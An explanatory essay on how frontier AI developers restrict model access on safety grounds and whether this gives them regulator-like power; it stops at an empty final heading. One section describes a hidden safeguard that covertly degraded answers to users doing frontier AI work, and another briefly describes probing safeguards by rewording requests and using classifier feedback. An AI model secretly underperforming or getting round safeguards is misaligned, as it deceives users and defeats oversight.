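# Private safety gatekeeping of frontier AI as a source of concentrated power

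## How do AI developers control who can use their models?

In safety gatekeeping, companies that build advanced AI models decide, on safety grounds, who may use them and for what. It matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them. Because these models can find and exploit software flaws and do research-grade biology, developers refuse some requests, exclude some customers, and keep less restricted versions for users they have vetted. Critics argue that this gives private companies something close to a regulator's power over rivals, researchers and even governments. Defenders reply that a public gatekeeper would be slower, less competent, or more prone to capture, meaning it would serve a company, a faction or an officeholder instead of the public.

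A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A developer can control who uses the model by keeping this file on its own servers, or a cloud partner's, and letting people send requests over the internet. The developer can then check each request, block it, or close the account that sent it. If the developer instead publishes the file, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

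### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to hold back a language model for safety reasons. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of the model, giving "malicious applications" as its reason in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

OpenAI released three larger versions over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, and it wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions, including Cornell University,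 studied the models under legal agreements or through a secured interface. OpenAI called this a "staged release", but MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the company began using that term only in May, so the plan seems to have taken shape after the first refusal.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 as largely negative, with some accusing the company of seeking publicity. There was little evidence either way on misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found a few people discussing it on public forums and almost nobody able to carry it out, but they could not see what states or serious criminals were doing. Meanwhile, students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Holding back GPT-2 delayed its full release by some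 months but gave OpenAI no control over what people did with it afterwards.

Developers can control who uses a model through structured access, which means serving it through a controlled interface instead of handing it over. The term comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which starts from the observation that software is both information and a tool. Shevlane argues that someone with only part of the information about a dual-use tool knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. The giver also can't take information back or stop the recipient from passing it on. Access to a tool can be limited to certain uses and revoked, like a keycard that opens only certain rooms and that the building's owner can cancel.

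Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from altering the model or building a copy, which would lack the use controls. GPT-2 does not count as structured access, because the smaller versions were weaker at everything, not just at dangerous tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could change it. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, counts because from 2020 approved customers reached it through a web page or an API, a channel through which other software sends requests to the model, and OpenAI could monitor what they did. Shevlane notes that the motive was partly commercial.

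He also anticipated the political objection that all this centralizes power in the hands of developers. His main reply was that governments could regulate access decisions, or developers could hand them to an outside body. He added that releasing a model openly gives each user freedom but gives nobody a say over how others use it. I think this second point is a good one, whether or not the first holds up.

 

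The reply about regulation relied on institutions that hardly existed in 2022. In 2026, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, still described developers as setting their access standards ad hoc.

### The controls

To open an account, customers must agree to terms of service and usage policies, which set out what they may not do and have become more specific over time. According to Shevlane, OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it generally allowed, those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). These rules don't stop people who are willing to lie, but they give the developer grounds to act once it notices a breach.

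Other rules exclude customers by location or ownership. OpenAI does not offer its security access program in every region. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever the companies operate. Without the ownership rule, a firm in one of these countries could get around a regional ban by using a subsidiary elsewhere.

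How well such rules work depends on how much the developer knows about its customers, so developers check identities. Some checks ask for a business registration number, while others require a passport and a live selfie. Developers apply the strictest checks to people who want restrictions lifted.

The next controls act on the request itself. Developers train models to refuse some requests outright. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example. But this training works poorly when a request is ambiguous. As OpenAI points out, the same request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone patching a program or from someone planning to break into it.

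Developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and stop the main model from answering some of them. Because a classifier sits outside the main model, a developer can tighten it, loosen it or switch it off for a particular customer without retraining anything. Classifiers also produce false positives, wrongly flagging harmless requests or users as dangerous, and a developer that wants to miss fewer attacks generally has to accept more false positives.

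When a request is flagged, the developer can refuse it or have a less capable model answer it, which is called fallback. The developer can close an account for repeated or serious abuse. It can also withdraw a particular privilege and leave the account open, and this isn't always the user's fault. OpenAI removed security access from some individuals because of a technical error in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

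Unlike all of these, a trusted access program gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it still declines to try the exploit on a live outside address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of users, responds to that last request by building the attack and demonstrating it on a test machine. These examples illustrate what a tier is, but because OpenAI picked them, they provide little evidence of how reliably the boundaries hold.

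### One model under two names

Anthropic put most of these controls into a single system on June 9, 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security organizations. The two use the same underlying model and cost the same, but have different safeguards.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, classifiers check each Fable 5 request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). If a request triggers a classifier, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice. The distillation check is a reproduction control in Shevlane's sense, since a rival that copied the model could serve it without any of the other safeguards.

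Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software. It also planned a separate program for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Anthropic can therefore grant separate permissions for different uses of the model. In return, it monitors use more closely, keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

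By Anthropic's early count, fallback to the weaker model occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes the many people who never ask about biology or security. Anthropic had arranged for *most* biology and chemistry requests to fall back, so a working biologist would have met the safeguard constantly. The figure also combines correct flags with false positives, so it doesn't show how often the system was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers were stricter than ideal, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would end up with the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

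On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it judged that its safeguards were strong enough, but acknowledged that they were still imprecise. It chose to release early with classifiers that blocked too much, and to narrow them later. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the public launch, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend both models until the end of the month.

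### Project Glasswing and how many organizations it reached

Anthropic had started Glasswing two months before, on April 7, 2026, around an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Partners would scan and repair their own systems before attackers got comparable models, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for the work.

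Published counts of Project Glasswing's members differ, mostly because of rounding and whether they include Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. The eleven outside organizations and the "over 40" others that also got access total slightly more than 50, which Anthropic later rounded to roughly 50. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

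The 150 organizations were added to Project Glasswing's existing members, as the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) correctly states, though some accounts have repeated 150 as the full membership. Tolomia (2026) adds the new and existing members together in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* gives "more than 200 companies and governments", which is consistent with the other figures if they were rounded down. The best estimate is about 200 members, but fewer had working access on June 2 because each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

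Anthropic chose the members, and its stated test was how much damage a successful attack on an organization's code would do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration scarce access, but it also favours large, well-connected organizations. Axios reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in.

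### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026. In April, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most would get existing models with fewer refusals. Only the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive and to handle extra security tasks.

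OpenAI presented this as a matter of principle. It said it wanted clear, objective criteria and as much automation as possible, and did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The process for individuals does look fairly mechanical. An applicant now needs an eligible paid plan, and must then turn on OpenAI's strictest account security and register a physical security key, a small device used to confirm the user's identity at login. Only then can the applicant start the identity check, which anyone shown to be under 18 fails. OpenAI then reviews the application. If it rejects the application, its support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

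For higher levels of access, the criteria are less objective. OpenAI's help page for the program lists "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors the company weighs. An identity check cannot measure that, so someone at OpenAI has to judge which defenders matter, which is close to the central decision the company said it wanted to avoid. A commercial contract does not guarantee access either.

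### Who runs these programs in late 2026

Both programs have grown and changed since the summer. OpenAI's is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic first widened access indirectly. In August, it began running Mythos 5 inside security products that return a list of flaws or a suggested patch but don't let customers prompt the model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This goes further than structured access, which lets people use a model without possessing it, because customers get the model's results without using it themselves.

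On October 6, Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers that include the Mythos line. The program had previously covered only Anthropic's less capable models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business verification; decision usually due in two days |
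| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of past security work; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organizations and governments | Malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Security key and identity check for individuals |
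| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized security testing | Approval by OpenAI, with a further approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers are fairly similar, except at the lowest level. An individual with Defense Access can use Anthropic's Mythos models, whereas Daybreak Blue on its own leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top general model. Neither company removes every limit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in all tiers, and OpenAI warns approved users that the models may still refuse some requests.

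The US government has a formal role in only one tier, Anthropic's Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without needing new approval for current models. An earlier version of the program's rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists reasons Anthropic might reject an organization, including operating in a legal environment where a state could compel access and serving mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

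RUSI notes that developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up access tiers. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. For now, developers run the programs themselves, writing the criteria, judging the applications and withdrawing access if they choose. An organization that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic judges the new application too.

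## Why might control over access amount to regulatory power?

A government agency that ran an access program like Anthropic's would be a regulator. Critics of safety gatekeeping think the likeness matters, and their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Access to frontier models is valuable.
2. Only a few developers supply it.
3. Those developers have wide discretion over whom they serve and for what.
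4. People they refuse have little recourse.

If all four are true, a developer can change what other people do by refusing them access, or by letting them know that it might, and little outside the company limits this power. The conclusion is about what developers are able to do, so it holds even if they use the power well.

### How well the premises hold

The value of access varies a lot between users. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, compares AI to railroads, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in the economy. For AI, this is mostly a prediction. Today, someone who wants help with letters loses little by using last year's model, while a company that must fix its software before attackers get a model like Claude Mythos could lose a great deal. That presumably explains the lobbying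 to get into Project Glasswing. Premise 1 is therefore strongest in security and biology, which are also the fields where developers restrict access most.

Premise 2 is easier to defend. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, adds that the necessary chips come from a handful of firms and reach developers through a small number of cloud providers, so new suppliers can't appear quickly. Part of Konwinski's complaint has little to do with safety, though. He objects that universities can no longer work at the frontier, but they would lack the computing power to train such models even if every developer dropped its restrictions.

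The best evidence for premise 3 is in the contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company suspend anyone's access "at any time without notice" and disclaim liability for doing so. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) list specific grounds for suspension, but one is OpenAI's determination that a person's use "could cause risk or harm" to the company, its users or anyone else. Since OpenAI decides whether that ground applies, it covers almost anything. Both companies also forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. These terms are for individuals, and businesses sign separate contracts that may protect them better.

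Users can contest a decision, but mostly only with the company that made it. Someone whose account Anthropic has closed can submit an appeal form, and the company's own Safeguards team reviews the case, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. OpenAI also hears appeals itself. After that, a user in the United States who has not opted out of arbitration can take most claims to a private arbitrator, but not as part of a class action. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, and Anthropic has a similar cap based on six months' fees. Winning would be hard, because the user would have to show that the company broke a contract that gives it wide discretion.

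Anthropic publishes figures on how its appeals turn out:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

In the 2026 figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), tens of thousands of people got their accounts back, so appealing can work. The figures are much less useful for estimating how often Anthropic bans people wrongly. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and the rest may include many spammers with throwaway accounts as well as people who gave up. The share of successful appeals more than tripled from the previous half-year, which could mean that the company made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them. The totals also cover every kind of ban, including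 those for opening an account from an unsupported country. "Little recourse" seems fair if it means recourse to anyone outside the company.

### What a regulator does, and what a developer does

Regulators make rules, license people, monitor them, judge cases and impose sanctions. Developers have a counterpart to each of these.

| Function | Public regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Issues regulations under a statute, often after public comment | Writes usage policies and access criteria, and revises them when it chooses |
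| Licensing | Grants permits to applicants who meet legal requirements | Checks identities and admits users to trusted access tiers |
| Monitoring | Inspects premises and demands records | Screens requests with safeguard classifiers and stores traffic |
| Judging cases | Hears objections and gives reasons, which a court can review | Has its own staff review bans and rejected applications |
| Imposing sanctions | Fines people and revokes licences | Warns users, sends requests to a weaker model, removes privileges or closes accounts |

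In one respect, a developer can enforce its rules more easily than a financial regulator can. The regulator usually learns of a forbidden trade after it has happened, but a developer's classifier can stop a forbidden request before the model answers it, without the developer first having to find the user or prove anything.

In other respects, a developer's control over access is much weaker than a regulator's power. A developer can't fine anyone or send inspectors to their offices, and its decisions apply only to its own service. This makes a single developer more like one hospital with strict hiring rules than like a medical board. A doctor who loses their licence can't practise at any hospital in the board's area, but someone who loses their OpenAI account can try Anthropic the same day.

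Regulators and developers also differ in where their authority comes from. A legislature creates a regulator and can abolish it, and administrative law requires the regulator to act within its powers and explain its decisions. A developer's authority comes from owning the model and from a contract that users accept when they sign up.

### Theories of private governance

Legal scholars addressed much of this question a decade ago, when social media companies were deciding what billions of people could post. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, used interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderated content. She found detailed rules, staff trained to apply them, procedures for reviewing posts before and after publication, and regular revisions in response to governments, journalists and outside groups. She concluded that existing legal analogies, such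 as broadcasters or newspaper editors, fit these companies badly, and that the companies were more accurately described as systems of governance between the state and the people who speak.

Klonick credited the platforms with opening up publishing to far more people and resisting some government demands for censorship, but her two main worries were unequal treatment and lack of accountability. Facebook and Twitter had both acknowledged applying different rules to Donald Trump than to ordinary users, and individuals often had no way to appeal. When a live video on Facebook of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared for a few hours in 2016, the company blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details.

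Klonick's description of the institutions applies quite well to AI developers, but the part about free speech applies less well because a developer that refuses to help someone write an exploit is withholding a tool rather than silencing a speaker. She argued that platforms had to pay some attention to users' expectations because they wanted those users to stay. The developers' case looks worse here, because people who were never admitted to a restricted program can't put pressure on the developer by leaving.

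Rahman (2018), in *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, argued that Google, Facebook and Amazon had become privately run infrastructure on which much economic and social activity relied. He identified several kinds of power that such companies hold, including gatekeeping power, and drew on the tradition of public utility regulation to answer how public policy should "govern these governors". His focus on dependence is useful for AI because a developer with an elaborate rulebook may still have little power if customers can do without its product. People probably already depend on frontier models to this degree in a few fields, but not yet in most.

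Konwinski applies the same vocabulary to AI. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a private company's consent to do advanced work, and says that such a company can start to see itself as the technology's governor. His example is Anthropic's policy, soon reversed, of quietly giving worse answers to people who seemed to be training rival models. He was bothered most that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He accepts that the dangers are real and that the people running these companies are mostly thoughtful, but argues that their good intentions "are not a governance system".

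Whether the decision was the developer's to make is a question of legitimacy, which Abiri (2026) treats most fully in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. He separates this from performance, since the public could reasonably ask who gave a developer the right to set its safeguards even if they were accurate and well designed. Abiri describes the guardrails of frontier models as part of a "de facto public authority" that private companies exercise without the usual public authorization.

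Abiri thinks better procedures solve only part of the problem. Meta set up an Oversight Board that works rather like a court and publishes reasoned opinions about what Facebook should remove. He thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having the power in the first place. Similarly, if a developer added a well-run appeals panel to its trusted access program, that would weaken premise 4 but wouldn't address the question of authorization.

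Abiri's theory alone can't settle whether developers lack legitimacy, because he defines legitimacy by what people believe, and users might trust a developer's judgement more than a government's. He also assumes that developers have regulatory power, so we can't use his argument to judge how much they have.

### Measuring the power

One way to measure a developer's power over a user is by the loss that exclusion would cause:

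*power over the user = value of the best model − value of the best remaining alternative*

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed the underlying idea in his 1962 paper *Power-Dependence Relations*. He treated one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. A party's dependence rises with how much it wants something the other party controls, and falls if it can get the same thing elsewhere. Premises 1 and 2 cover these two factors in turn.

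A hypothetical firm earns $10m a year using the best model, which comes from developer A. It would earn $9m with developer B's model and $7m with an open-weight model, which nobody can stop it from running. There are no other suppliers, and these amounts are net of the cost of using each model.

If A refuses to serve the firm, the firm switches to B and loses $1m. If both A and B refuse, the firm falls back on the open-weight model and loses $3m. If only B refuses, the firm loses nothing, because it wasn't using B's model.

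So A's power over the firm is $1m, B's is zero, and together they have $3m. The joint figure is larger than the sum because the firm can turn to one developer if the other refuses. Once A has refused, B's power rises from zero to $2m. Measuring each developer's power separately can therefore understate the power of the group.

The measure also shows why the loss amounts to power rather than bad luck. Suppose A will serve the firm only if it drops a line of research worth $800,000 a year. The firm should agree, because losing A would cost it $1m. If the research is worth $1.2m, the firm should leave for B. But if B has the same rule, the firm should drop any research worth less than $3m, the cost of losing both. A's rule then works much like a law with a $3m fine. The two developers don't have to conspire for this to happen. Similar policies are enough, although sharing lists of banned users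 would make it more likely.

Real cases are more complicated. Switching suppliers takes time and money. If the firm had to spend $500,000 rebuilding its software around B's model, A's power in the first year would be $1.5m. The best alternative may also come from the same developer. When Anthropic's classifiers send a biologist's question to an older model, the biologist loses only the difference between the new model's answer and the best answer still available, which may be the older model's. A firm that has never had access to a restricted model can only guess how much it would earn by using it.

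The number excludes harm to others, such as patients of a hospital that can't find the flaws in its own systems. It also doesn't show whether a refusal is justified. If a criminal gang would have made $10m from ransomware, a developer's refusal causes it a large loss, as the safeguard is meant to.

It also does not cover premises 3 and 4. Two developers might each be able to cost a firm $1m, but one may do so on a whim while the other needs a published reason that an outside judge can check. This difference matters a great deal to philosophers who study domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dominating power as in some sense unconstrained, often "arbitrary or discretionary", and as a matter of degree. On a common version of this view, the firm has a complaint against the first developer even if that developer never refuses anyone, because the firm has to keep that developer's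 goodwill.

### Can't any seller choose its customers?

Defenders of the developers can object to premise 3 by saying that private companies turn customers away all the time, and that nobody calls a restaurant a regulator because it has a dress code. They can accept that developers have wide discretion and still argue that such discretion is ordinary.

Businesses can mostly choose their customers, within limits such as discrimination law. But the argument that control over access amounts to regulatory power doesn't rest on that discretion alone. It also depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. If one restaurant refuses a diner, they can eat next door and lose almost nothing. Where customers depend on a good and have few places to get it, the law has often treated the seller differently, and Rahman draws on this tradition.

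The reply does succeed against one simple remedy, requiring developers to serve everyone, as telephone companies must. Klonick rejected that model for social media, arguing that platforms that moderate content are not neutral carriers. It suits AI developers even less, because they would have to serve attackers too.

### Doesn't competition solve the problem?

Competition is a more serious objection, and it applies to premise 2. In the example, B's presence cuts the cost of being refused by A from $3m to $1m. If B's model were as good as A's, the cost would be zero. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by months, also limit the power of all the developers combined.

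This objection succeeds against the strongest version of the argument, in which each developer governs its users more or less alone, because most people whom one developer refuses can get something nearly as good from another.

Competition is a weaker check on a developer's control over access when that developer is ahead. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a company outside the program couldn't simply buy an equivalent. Such a gap may last only a few months, but even a short delay can matter in security.

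Changing supplier helps a refused user less when developers refuse the same people. Developers worry about the same dangers and run similar checks, so a security researcher with no employer and no published work is likely to look doubtful to more than one of them. Common standards would make such shared refusals more likely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour bodies that would set standards for frontier models, certify compliance and be able to limit access to the most dangerous systems. Such a body might be more accountable than any developer, but a user who failed to meet its standards could no longer avoid them by changing supplier.

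### Isn't it just prudence?

One reply is that a company that holds back a dangerous product is behaving responsibly, and it would be strange to accuse it of seizing power. This again most directly challenges premise 3, because a developer has little discretion if the danger is so plain that any sensible company would do the same.

Even critics largely accept this reply in the case of Mythos. Just Security calls Anthropic's choices reasonable. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power and distracts from fixing weak software, but concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right. So the reply succeeds as a defence of the decision to restrict Mythos.

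It doesn't refute the argument, however. A drug company that withdraws a harmful pill withdraws it from everyone, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some organizations and not to others. The model's danger didn't determine which ones, so someone had to decide whether a regional hospital network should come before a foreign bank, which is the sort of choice a licensing authority makes. Just Security also points out that in April no regulator could have ordered Anthropic to withhold the model, and that another company might choose differently.

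Defenders of private gatekeeping can still question whether anyone else would choose better. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a dilemma that partly supports both sides. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, but if they rely on industry to set the standards, private actors end up making decisions about values that belong to the public. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so at least one person close to these decisions considers the second problem real.

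Since June, developers have had less freedom than the word "regulator" suggests. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that developers are only nominally free to release models, because they must now satisfy officials who apply secret standards at their own discretion. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block a release when outside tests show unacceptable risks. That power can restrain a developer that gives too many people access, but it doesn't help a hospital or a researcher that a developer has wrongly kept out.

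## Have developers used safety restrictions against rivals?

A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons may also gain commercially, especially if the person it refuses is building a competing model. In the best-documented example, the policy Konwinski objected to, Anthropic deliberately weakened Claude Fable 5's help for people developing frontier models without telling them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also cut off rivals, or companies that rivals owned or were about to buy, though they didn't always give safety as the reason.

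### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its announcement described the three visible safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The company disclosed a fourth only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains a model across many machines, or designing AI chips.

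Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original, which gives three examples of how the company might do this:

- **Prompt modification** means changing the text of a request before the model processes it.
- **Steering vectors** are patterns of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
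- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** means training a small number of parameters to change how the model behaves, while leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These shares are small partly because few organizations train frontier models. Nobody outside the company could check the estimate, because users could not tell when the safeguard had affected them.

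Some reports, including WinBuzzer's, mistakenly describe the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation. Anthropic contrasted the two safeguards in the original passage, and the one against distillation was visible from the start. They also cover different activities, since someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a training program wants help with engineering, not answers to train a model on.

Anthropic gave both a safety reason and a contractual one for the restriction from the beginning. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company is concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It worries in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement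 would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, rewording a request until the warning disappears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a technique from the UK's AI Security Institute that improves its prompts by checking whether a classifier flags them. The hidden safeguard makes answers slightly worse, which is a less clear signal. Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard let it aim more narrowly and affect fewer innocent users.

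But if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat, why not hide safeguards against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent? The essay raises this question but doesn't settle it. One possible answer is that hiding them would endanger defenders. A hospital that received a deliberately weak security review might think its software was safe. Deliberately weak advice about training a model misleads people in the same way, although usually with less at stake.

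### The objections and the reversal

Nathan Lambert, who builds open-weight models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected that the company was misleading its users and had no good reason to treat AI research differently from its other areas of concern. He asked why, if Anthropic could openly send biology questions to a weaker model, it couldn't do the same with AI research. He concluded that the measure had far more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

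Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more worried that the policy would damage the credibility of other safety measures. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, he thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He also suggested that it might draw the attention of antitrust authorities.

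Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. The frontier would therefore keep advancing while the gap between Anthropic and everyone else grew. This is a good objection to Anthropic's reasoning about the overall pace of AI. It is weaker against the worry about careless rivals, since Anthropic presumably doesn't consider itself careless.

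Howard proposed the opposite of Anthropic's policy (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The developer with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard said the frontier then couldn't advance, "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His proposal would still slow the leader down, which Anthropic's policy did not.

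Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, while API customers would receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that this would produce more false positives, because a visible safeguard had to be broader to be as hard to evade.

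Mowshowitz praised the speed of the reversal and argued that the 0.03% estimate was a poor measure of the policy's harm. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could now suspect sabotage, so the policy could damage the trust of many more users than it directly affected. He thought that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have done less harm.

After the reversal, Anthropic no longer hid the restriction but kept it in place. It also began to put more weight on national security, telling WIRED that the safeguard kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimize their own AI chips (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). In a blog post under the same headline, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

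The restriction still applies to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes it as covering a narrow set of tasks, including low-level programming for "certain non-standard chips", which fits the national security explanation. Anthropic charges for requests that this safeguard blocks before the model answers, to discourage probing. It justifies the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, this category had one of the lowest false positive rates. That weakens the original case for secrecy, since a visible safeguard turned out to be fairly precise after a few months of work.

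### Why a developer might refuse to help its rivals

A developer that tests its models and guards them well may have a careless rival whose models are equally capable. If the careful developer's model speeds up the rival's research, a dangerous and poorly guarded model will arrive sooner. That model will put even people who never use it at risk, because it could help someone design a virus. Contracts don't solve the problem, since the least careful developers may also be the least likely to obey them.

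Developers can also argue that a lead gives them time for more safety work, because a developer with a close rival can't easily slow down without being overtaken. On June 4, five days before the Fable launch, Anthropic published a post calling for an option to slow AI development, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic wanted to give society, and research on making AI systems behave as intended, a chance to keep up.

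This argument works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept Mythos-class models from the general public for two months, which cost it sales, but it continued to use them internally, so it more clearly used its lead to delay release than to slow research.

It is also unclear how much Fable 5 would have helped a rival. Anthropic judged that the underlying model wasn't close to replacing its own researchers, and found that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The model therefore fell short of Anthropic's threshold for the risks of automated research. This makes the safety case less urgent than it would be for a model that could do the research alone, but doesn't contradict it, because a model below the threshold could still help a rival considerably.

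A rival that couldn't get Fable 5's full help could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The safeguard's effect, like the measure of power in the previous section, therefore depends on the gap between the best model and the best remaining alternative. If that gap is small, the safeguard does little for safety and gives Anthropic little power over its rivals.

### Contracts and cutoffs

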